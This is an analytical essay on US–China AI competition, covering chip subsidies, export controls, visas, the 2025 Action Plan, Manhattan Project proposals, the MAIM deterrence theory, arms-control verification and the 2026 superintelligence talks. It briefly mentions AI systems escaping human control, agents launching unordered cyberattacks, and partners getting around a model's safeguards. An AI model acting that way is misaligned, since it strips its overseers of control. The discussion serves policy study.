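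Congress authorizes spending up to a ceiling, then provides the money in a separate appropriation, which can be smaller. For fiscal 2024 it had authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation but appropriated about $9 billion. The commission's allies were strongest on the armed services committees, which write authorizations, not appropriations. Private American investment in AI was also large, at more than $109 billion in 2024 according to CSIS. Its analysts argue that public research serves a different purpose, but a member of Congress looking for savings could easily conclude that AI did not need federal money.

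The cheaper research proposals did better. The commissioners asked the government to triple the number of national AI research institutes, university groups that each received about $4 million a year. The number grew from seven in 2020 to 25 by 2023, although the National Science Foundation had already been planning to add more. Congress wrote a new technology directorate within the National Science Foundation into law instead of creating the separate National Technology Foundation that the commission wanted. The directorate was closer to what Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young had proposed in a May 2020 bill.

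The commissioners had also proposed a national computing resource to give researchers outside the big companies access to processors and data. The fiscal 2021 defence act set up a task force to design one. In January 2023 the task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, and a year later the National Science Foundation opened a pilot that relied heavily on donated computing. The pilot has since supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with contributions from 13 agencies and 28 private organisations, according to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The commission shares the credit with Stanford academics, who had campaigned for a similar "national research cloud". The task force argued for the resource mainly as a way to widen access, an argument that does not depend on competition with China.

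### The council, the academy and the 2025 deadline

President Biden never created the Technology Competitiveness Council that the commissioners wanted the vice president to chair. He gave the director of the White House science office a cabinet seat and put a deputy national security adviser in charge of cyber and emerging technology. These officials' duties partly overlapped with the council's proposed role, but existing offices settled their disputes as before. Existing White House offices also wrote the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025.

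The commission proposed a digital service academy, a degree-granting university that would educate students in exchange for years of government work, but Congress did not found it. In 2021 the Biden administration started a two-year fellowship called the US Digital Corps. Its name resembles that of another of the commission's proposals, but that proposal was for a permanent corps of technologists already in government, modelled on the Army's medical corps.

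Without the academy, the Pentagon had a harder time becoming "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI had called the shortage of skilled people "the greatest impediment" to that goal. The Pentagon did reorganise in 2022, merging the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and several other offices into a single office for data and AI. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and justified it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The armed forces had reportedly received hundreds of these systems by the deadline.

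The commission let the Pentagon set its own performance goals, so nobody can say for certain whether the Pentagon met the commission's deadline. The armed forces now use AI in war. In the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the co-chairs of a later commission mention confirmed uses in at least two operations, in Venezuela and Iran. These uses reveal little about the training and data systems that the earlier commission thought readiness required.

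### Chips: paying for factories

NSCAI's commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Each generation fits more transistors into the same area and takes roughly two or three years to develop. The target was odd, because the commissioners also wrote that the country was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for making the best chips. American companies led in design and in some of the machinery, but the manufacturing lead was mostly Taiwan's.

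The commission proposed to pay for chip factories in the United States and to slow down China's. It asked for about $35 billion in additional federal support for domestic chip research and factories, a figure that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip companies' trade group, welcomed in *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021). The commission also wanted a tax credit worth 40 per cent of a company's investment in chip manufacturing.

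In August 2022 Congress provided more money than that and a smaller credit through the CHIPS Act, the chip portion of the CHIPS and Science Act: $39 billion in grants, $13 billion for research and related programmes, and a 25 per cent tax credit (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2024). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation asked Congress in *Extend the Semiconductor Sector Investment Credit* (2024) to keep the credit beyond the end of 2026. Congress instead raised it to 35 per cent in its 2025 tax law and kept the deadline for starting construction.

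The commission did not originate any of this. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner had introduced the CHIPS for America Act in June 2020, nine months before the final report, and Congress had authorized its programmes in the fiscal 2021 defence act but had not funded them. Then a worldwide chip shortage stopped production at American car factories, and Intel and other manufacturers lobbied hard for the grants. The commission probably helped by giving members who disliked subsidies a security reason to vote for them, but those members would have heard the same reason from many other people.

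The Biden White House presented the CHIPS and Science Act as a way to lower costs, create jobs, strengthen supply chains and "counter China", in that order. To serve the last aim, the law bars companies that accept grants from substantially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. President Trump, who thought tariffs would work better, told Congress in March 2025 that the law was "a horrible, horrible thing". That August his administration converted some of Intel's unpaid grants into a government stake in the company.

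Companies responded with plans for about $450 billion of investment and 17 new factories. If they build everything, the United States could make nearly 30 per cent of the most advanced chips by 2032, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security Regarding Its Section 232* (2025). Congress came closer to meeting this request than any of the commission's other large ones, though the tax credit fell short. The commissioners deserve credit at most for backing a bill that was already in progress.

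### Chips: slowing China down

Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or know-how abroad. NSCAI's *Chapter 14* says the government should use them to keep sensitive equipment from rivals and "to slow competitors' efforts to develop indigenous industries", but warns that too much protection could stifle innovation at home. A companion "blueprint", also titled *Chapter 14* (2021), includes draft principles for a presidential order, one of which is that controls "will not supplant investment and innovation".

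The commissioners' main target was lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Netherlands had already stopped their sale to China in 2019 under American pressure, according to van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. The commissioners also wanted to stop sales of the older immersion machines, which print through a layer of water and can make fairly advanced chips with more steps. They asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse export licences by default for tools that could make chips at the 16-nanometre generation or better.

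They asked for much less on finished AI chips. After evidence emerged that American chips were running a surveillance supercomputer in Xinjiang, they proposed limiting uses that violate human rights rather than cutting China off from the chips altogether.

The Biden administration went further. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in such technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, Schmidt's successor to the commission, and the goal he rejected was close to the one the commissioners had set 18 months earlier. Like the commission's "targeted" cuts, the new goal had no clear stopping point.

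Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of tools for advanced chip factories. It also limited the help Americans could give those factories. It cited China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons research, and human rights abuses. Analysts at CSIS (2025) describe the controls as a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy.

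The commission's influence here is plausible but hard to isolate. Commissioner Jason Matheny worked in the Biden White House with Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, who came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre he had founded. Khan had published proposals for controlling chipmaking tools. The commissioners and the officials who wrote the rules therefore drew on the same small group of experts, and the officials might have reached the same policy without the report. They also had a precedent in the first Trump administration's controls on the Chinese company Huawei.

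The 2022 rules were stricter than the commission's advice on chips and looser on tools. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, objects that the country-wide controls covered only the most advanced equipment and that toolmakers kept selling China "vast quantities" of other capable machines. State-owned companies accounted for 69 per cent of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes Chinese manufacturers buying older immersion machines and adapting them to make advanced chips. It proposes remedies including a country-wide presumption of denial, which is very nearly what the commissioners had asked for five years earlier.

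Companies also designed products to fit under the limits. Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips that the Commerce Department judged "nearly comparable" for training AI models. The department widened the rules in October 2023 and issued major updates in December 2024 and January 2025. The January update capped sales of AI chips to most of the world, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

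Trump's officials then cited competition with China as a reason to sell it chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended renewed sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, arguing that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Sullivan and Lutnick both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they disagreed about whether to sell chips to China. Whether selling them helps the United States stay ahead depends on how quickly China could replace the chips it was denied.

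By November 2026 the administration was tightening the rules again, this time against Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports new limits on remote access to advanced chips. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes an interim final rule, which an agency issues without first waiting for public comment. The rule increases scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres and requires licences for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, lists them as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

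The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). At the time, House Democrats were seeking records on how officials had handled an investigation in Singapore into diverted chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026) also connects the rule with that scandal, which seems to explain the rule's timing better than anything the commissioners wrote in 2021.

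### Why scientists' visas fared worse than chip controls

The commissioners thought America's appeal to foreign scientists was harder for other countries to copy than its money or hardware. In NSCAI's *Chapter 10*, they asked Congress to give permanent residence to any vetted foreigner with a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from an American university and a job offer in one of those fields. They wanted to double the annual number of employment-based green cards from 140,000 and to reissue more than 326,000 that the government had not used. They also proposed new visas for entrepreneurs and for specialists in emerging technologies.

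Congress enacted none of this. In February 2022 the House voted to exempt many foreign scientists with advanced degrees from the green card limits, as part of its version of the chips bill. Senator Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the committee responsible for immigration, objected to putting immigration measures in that bill, and the negotiators dropped the exemption. In two successive defence bills the House also approved a much smaller measure, a special visa for scientists essential to military technology, starting with ten in the first year. Negotiators removed it both times.

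Officials achieved more with their existing powers. In January 2022 the Biden administration clarified how scientists could qualify for two immigration categories. One lets people with advanced degrees apply without an employer if their work serves the national interest. Approvals for scientists and engineers in that category rose from 5,600 in fiscal 2019 to about 21,000 in fiscal 2023. In September 2025, by contrast, President Trump used executive power to impose a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. He said he was protecting American workers.

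The difference between chip and visa policy therefore has a lot to do with who can act. The Commerce Department can change export controls under a law that Congress passed in 2018, without a new vote or much money. Issuing more green cards requires legislation, and any immigration bill becomes part of the wider fight over the border. Chip subsidies also needed Congress, but a few large companies stood to gain billions of dollars and could promise factories in particular states, while foreign graduate students have no comparable lobby.

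Schools are even harder to change, since Congress never passed the second National Defense Education Act, and states and local districts run most of the system it was meant to improve. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 4* adds that progressives see help for gifted science students as help for the already advantaged, that conservatives prefer to leave training to markets and local government, and that companies complain about workers' skills but put education "low on the totem pole" when they lobby. ITIF uses even more martial language than the commissioners did, but still thinks the change it wants may be nearly impossible.

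The race framing may have worked against the visa proposals. The commissioners told Congress that Chinese theft of technology cost the United States $300 billion to $600 billion a year. They also said that 85 to 90 per cent of Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States stayed there, and that the country should welcome them. A politician who accepts the claim about theft will find it awkward to campaign for welcoming Chinese graduates. But bills to admit more skilled workers had been failing long before the commission existed, and they would have helped Indians as much as Chinese, so the framing is at most a secondary cause.

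### The AI Action Plan

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's July 2025 plan, states that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and describes itself as the "roadmap to win the race". The administration had received submissions from AI companies, several of which had asked for lighter regulation, citing competition with China.

The plan keeps much of the commission's programme, including support for the national computing resource, faster military adoption, tighter controls on chipmaking tools and closer work with allies. Its central premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. This is a version of the commission's argument about first movers, but with the advantage coming from size rather than speed. The evidence for it is no better than the evidence for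 the earlier argument. The United States already had the largest AI industry in 2025, yet DeepSeek had still come close to the best public American models.

The plan's wording is harder than the commission's. The commission usually wrote of "leadership", while the plan more often uses "dominance", which leaves less room for allies with strong industries of their own. In 2021 the commission said that the AI race was not like the race to the moon, but the plan cites American victory in the space race as a precedent for winning this one. The White House used the same vocabulary a year later in *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), which has a chapter on "securing U.S. dominance" in emerging technologies.

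The plan has no target like the $32 billion, no programme for attracting foreign scientists and none of the commission's proposals for restraint, although the Biden administration had acted on some of them. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was close to the promise the commissioners had wanted from China. The plan treats China mainly as a rival to outsell, to keep away from advanced chips and to oppose in international bodies.

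In place of these measures the plan offers deregulation, which had little part in the commission's report. Under the plan, agencies are to look for rules that hinder AI. In January 2026 the Justice Department formed a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The commissioners thought the government was doing too little, and in 2021 they wrote that a "passive national approach" that relied too heavily on companies "will not win this strategic competition". The plan also treats AI as a competition to win, but it more often presents government as the obstacle.

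The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public records in August 2026. It judged that agencies had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and were still working on nine. It could not verify the other 33. Agencies made the most progress on recommendations they could meet by publishing guidance or requesting comments. There was much less evidence of finished data centres, trained workers or signed export deals. The commission's proposals had followed a similar pattern, leading to new boards and reports more readily than to funding.

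The administration has also extended export controls from hardware to AI models. In June 2026 it temporarily limited foreigners' access to a new Anthropic system after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards. The danger was that anyone might misuse the model, and it would have existed without a race against China.

### A second commission

In June 2026 a private commission assembled by the Atlantic Council published its own plan. Four members of Congress served as honorary co-chairs, but Congress did not appoint the commissioners. Thirteen of the 19 were listed as working for technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic, a larger share than on the 2019 commission. This matters for some of the advice, such as the report's call for "calibrated" export controls, a word that both Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips, and Anthropic, which wants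 stricter limits, can accept.

These commissioners kept the older argument's main claims. They wrote that authoritarian states use AI to control their people and extend their influence, that competitors are closing the gap "faster than anticipated", and that the United States must keep its lead. They also repeated three of the first commission's requests from 2021, for more federal research money, more chip factories at home and immigration reform, which suggests that much of that programme remained undone.

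The Atlantic Council commissioners differ from their predecessors, and from the White House, in what they think leadership requires. They put public trust first, and treat clear safeguards and visible benefits for citizens as conditions for competing. They also give adopting AI the same priority as inventing it, which is close to Jeffrey Ding's view of how countries gain from general-purpose technologies.

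They also proposed a national scorecard to track American performance in innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy and alliances. The first commission had asked the country to win without saying how to tell whether it had won. Congress could use a scorecard to see which parts of a strategy were working, but not to determine when the race was over.

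## Manhattan Projects, deterrence and arms control as models for superintelligence

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote about narrow systems, which do particular tasks, and set aside the question of machines with general intelligence. Writers who expect such machines think the race has an end. They distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people at most mental work, from superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people at nearly all of it.

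Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence. AI systems that help with AI research produce better systems, which help more, and the cycle may speed up into an "intelligence explosion". A country that was a few months ahead when this began could end up far ahead, because its automated researchers would keep improving while its rival's caught up. The commission's co-chairs made a weaker claim in 2020, that AI was speeding up invention. Rendall and colleagues also report doubts, because new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, and spies could make any lead brief. But a government that thinks a rival might come to dominate the world will act before researchers resolve these doubts.

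Americans who worry about superintelligence have mostly looked to nuclear history, where they find three policies: build the weapon first, threaten anyone who tries to build it, or agree on limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the analogy, but a government that copies a nuclear policy needs it to work for AI, and nuclear policies worked because of particular features of nuclear weapons.

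### A Manhattan Project for AI

The Manhattan Project was a Second World War program, although people often cite it alongside Cold War precedents such as Sputnik. The US Army took charge of it in 1942. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, cost about $2 billion and tested a bomb in July 1945. The scientists who had urged the government to act feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By 1942, the German army had given up on building one in time for the war. Allied investigators learned this in late 1944, but the Americans continued the project and used the bomb against Japan.

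In September 2020 the House Armed Services Committee's Future of Defense Task Force, led by the Democrat Seth Moulton and the Republican Jim Banks, recommended winning the AI race "using the Manhattan Project as a model". Its specific proposals were much more modest and had little in common with that project. The members wanted every major weapons programme to consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it received money. They also wanted the United States to lead in drafting a global treaty on AI, in the vein of the Geneva Conventions and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

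The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission meant the comparison more literally. In November 2024 it asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Congress would give AI, cloud and data centre companies multiyear contracts. The Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders ahead of others. Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in a widely read series of essays that the government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought companies could not protect AGI from Chinese spies.

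President Trump used the name again on 24 November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission with an order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He assigned the work to the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that grew out of the original project. The department was to join its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, where researchers could train models and run AI agents that test hypotheses. It had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. Trump described a race for "global technology dominance" in the order, but the programme is for using AI in science, and he did not make AGI its goal.

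Of these proposals, only the 2024 one depends on AI resembling the bomb, and it requires a close resemblance. A crash programme suits a goal that everyone will recognise when they reach it. In 1942 physicists did not know whether a bomb would work, but they knew what success would look like. There is no such test for AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that many experts expect it within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived, so officials could disagree about whether the programme had finished even when judging the same system.

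The government also had to build the bomb itself, because no company had reason to spend heavily on separating uranium isotopes. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made more than $300 billion in capital investments in 2025, much of it for data centres. These companies don't lack money, but a federal programme could offer them faster permits, electricity and better protection against spies, which may be worth having.

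Secrecy would also be difficult to maintain. Soviet spies helped end the American nuclear monopoly after four years. Hatz summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even under security as tight as at Los Alamos. Rivals would then stay close behind, leaving the leader very little time for safety research. AI may be harder to guard than the bomb was. Soviet agents obtained a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plants before it could use the design. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished product and need only chips to run it.

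### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Eric Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argued against a Manhattan Project for AI and proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither dared to strike first.

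Their reasoning has four steps.

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could disarm or dominate its rivals. A state that built it and lost control could destroy everyone.
2. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and they cannot safely wait to see which.
3. They have the means to stop it. Spies can find out how far the work has got, hackers can spoil a training run or damage a power supply, and missiles can hit a data centre, which is too big to hide.
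4. Each government can foresee all this, so it does not attempt to gain sole control.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that this deterrence already existed but was unstable, because the United States and China could each sabotage the other's projects. They wanted governments to make clear what would provoke an attack and to agree on a ladder of responses that started with spying and covert sabotage. They also wanted data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Hatz notes that the strategy has two other parts, which are keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and strengthening American competitiveness. Much of what it proposes on competitiveness, such as making more chips at home, repeats what Schmidt's commission had asked for in 2021.

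Their case against a Manhattan Project follows from the second and third steps. They wrote that its supporters assume "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". Germany could not have bombed Los Alamos during the war, and did not know there was a reason to. A giant AI complex in the American desert would appear in satellite photographs during construction, and China could attack it through computer networks. To keep the project secure, the government would also have to exclude many of the foreign-born researchers on whom American AI depends.

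This argument is stronger than the theory of deterrence that comes with it, because it requires only that China would react somehow. China might never bomb Nevada, but it could respond to an American bid for sole control with its own. That is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Deterrence, by contrast, requires each side to notice the forbidden act, roughly agree on what it is, and believe that the other would punish it.

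Detection is hard because satellites may miss the most important progress. They can find a data centre, but they cannot show whether the engineers inside have found a better training method. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an "observability problem". Even published work can go unnoticed. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American investors, although the company had described its underlying model a month earlier. Intelligence agencies presumably read more carefully than investors do, but a secret project would publish less. Rendall and colleagues add that, because AI "escapes easy counting", two governments may each think they are ahead and expect to win a war.

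The threshold is just as unclear. Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, whereas companies improve AI a little every month. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested watching for an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems doing AI research without people. That is sensible, because this step is the most likely to turn a small lead into a large one, but people may withdraw from the work gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do. A rival that attacked now would risk a war over software tools, but it might be too late if it waited for certainty.

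A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would also risk escalation, because it would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power and an American president might well respond in kind. A threat to launch one would be believable only if China seemed to think that American superintelligence would be worse than a nuclear war. A leader who doubts that superintelligence is possible would not make such a threat or believe it.

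The defenders' best reply is that sabotage can stay small. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without causing a war. But Iran installed new machines and kept enriching uranium. AI developers can recover more easily because they save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a crash may set them back hours or days. Hidden corruption of the data or code could do more harm, but it deters nobody until the victim discovers it, and the victim can then start repairing the damage and fixing the vulnerability.

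Mutual assured destruction rests on the certainty of retaliation. Submarines at sea provide that certainty because no surprise attack can destroy them all. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on a country's ability to sabotage a rival's AI, and nothing equivalent protects that ability. Better AI could help the leading country defend its networks, so the threat of sabotage might weaken just as it began to matter. MAIM also threatens a state for trying to acquire a weapon, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens a state for using one.

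The closer nuclear precedent is therefore a preventive attack on a weapons programme, which governments have carried out mainly against much weaker states. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, when China could not have hit back at the United States, but President Johnson decided against it. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq hid its nuclear work and put more money into it. If the United States would not attack a poor country that was about to test a bomb, threats to attack a nuclear-armed superpower over an AI training run are hard to believe.

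### What arms control would have to count

Early nuclear arms control relied on what each side could observe for itself. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because instruments could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union refused to allow as many inspections as the Americans wanted. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile launchers instead of warheads, since satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not show how many warheads a missile carried. They let inspectors into each other's missile bases only after a 1987 treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency separately tracks uranium and plutonium in civilian plants.

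All of this relied on the physical nature of the weapons. A bomb needs scarce material that only large plants can produce, and tests and missiles are hard to hide. AI partly shares these features, and how far it does depends on what inspectors would try to count.

- **Chips** are the best match. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could in principle follow them from the factory to the data centre. Hatz describes several proposals that treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. One is Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits and withhold essential supplies from states that stay outside. The weakness is that algorithms improve. The same chips can train a stronger model next year, so a fixed limit on chips becomes looser every year.
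- **Training runs** are harder to check. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a method in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the run. Inspectors could then take a sample of chips, compare the fingerprints with the record, and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the results agreed. This requires trustworthy chips and a count of where they all are.
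- **Trained models** are the worst match. A model is a file, and a copy fits on storage that one person can carry. No inspector could show that a government had deleted its last one.
- **Use** may matter most and shows least. The same data centre can answer customers' questions in the morning and run automated AI research in the afternoon, with the same chips and much the same demand for electricity.

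A treaty on large training runs therefore looks possible, at least while such runs need vast numbers of advanced chips, but a treaty on possessing superintelligence does not. A trained model is more like a small laboratory with peaceful uses than a missile silo, so the history of biological weapons is a warning about treaties on possession. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme.

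A limit can favor one country even if everyone can verify it perfectly. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that they expect rivals to view AI proposals that lock in one country's lead in the same way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Beijing would see a freeze on AI at today's levels much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, unless Chinese leaders came to fear superintelligence itself more than they feared American superintelligence.

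Sharing safety technology is a less demanding form of cooperation. Jeffrey Ding has also studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and why it sometimes did not. In Hatz's summary, governments could help each other with more complex systems only when they trusted each other and worked together closely, because the help risked exposing secrets. AI testing would face the same problem, because an engineer who explains to a rival how to find a dangerous ability in a model also reveals something about what that model can do.

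### The talks of 2026

The Geneva talks of May 2024 went badly. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that September, while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails.

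The two presidents met at the White House on 24 September. According to the American fact sheet quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, they established a US–China "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and planned its next exchange for November at the latest. They also agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

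"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. A few days later he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The dialogue could therefore cover only chatbots and not the kind of machine that Hendrycks and Schmidt had in mind.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some observers likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it. Before the summit the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but each government would still decide which incidents qualified. The United States and the Soviet Union were more exact in 1971, when they promised to tell each other at once about any accident or unexplained incident that might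 set off a nuclear weapon. An AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear detonation. It might be a cyberattack by an agent that nobody ordered to attack, and a government may not want to admit that it, or a company on its territory, has lost control of an agent.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though its reporters saw no major breakthrough. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately wrote in a post that Stan quotes that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

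Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat larger ambitions on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared testing methods would be a useful start for any later agreement, since inspectors cannot enforce a limit on a dangerous ability until both sides measure it the same way. Sharing these methods would not give either side a right to inspect anything.

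Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first statement would cover even the split-second decisions of an air defence system that fires by itself. The second would exempt such systems, and perhaps also drones that choose their own targets once an officer has approved the operation.

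The Chinese government's account was even vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it did not mention an agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that, more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Trump had rejected global regulation of AI while he was still in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

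The promise goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is just as hard to verify. It limits how armies use AI but not how powerful AI may become, so it would not slow a race to superintelligence. Bessent told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

Bessent also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips "as they try to build out their own chip stack", though he thought they were probably many years behind. This trend will make arms control harder, because chips are the part of AI that inspectors could most easily count, and once China makes its own, only China will know how many it has. For now, most of the best chips come from a few firms in countries friendly to the United States, which could supply the sales records.

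## Whether China is in the race the reports describe

Threats of sabotage and treaties on chips are both meant to respond to a Chinese attempt to build superintelligence before the United States does. American documents seldom examine whether China is making that attempt. They usually treat the claim that China wants to lead the world in AI, which is easy to support, as proof that it is racing to superintelligence. They then cite signs that China is catching up as evidence of both the ambition and the race. But a government can want a leading AI industry without believing that superintelligence is possible, and Chinese companies can close the gap with American ones whatever their government believes.

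### What the 2017 plan aims for

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its AI plan on 20 July 2017. The plan, translated by DigiChina as *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), aimed for Chinese technology to match the world's most advanced by 2020, for some of it to lead by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also called for a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan in 2025 and 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) in 2030.

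American readers were right to see an ambition to lead in China's goal for 2030, which includes reaching "world-leading levels" in AI theory, technology and applications. The same sentence calls for China to become the "primary" AI innovation centre, but this is a little less definite in Chinese. *Zhuyao*, the word translated as "primary", can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major AI innovation centre" is a possible reading.

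The Americans were also right to see rivalry. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted to build a Chinese "first-mover advantage". In 2021 the American commissioners said they knew about the same advantage, but the Chinese planners offered no better evidence for it than the Americans did. The planners listed defence among the uses of AI and wanted military and civilian researchers to share results. They also thought AI could help the authorities to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so keep society stable.

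Most of the plan's reasons for developing AI are domestic, though. Growth was slowing, the population was ageing, and the planners hoped AI would improve factories, hospitals and pensions. They admitted that China lacked original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. None of the goals for 2020, 2025 or 2030 mentions superintelligence. The closest is a hope for "major breakthroughs" by 2030 in fields such as "brain-inspired intelligence".

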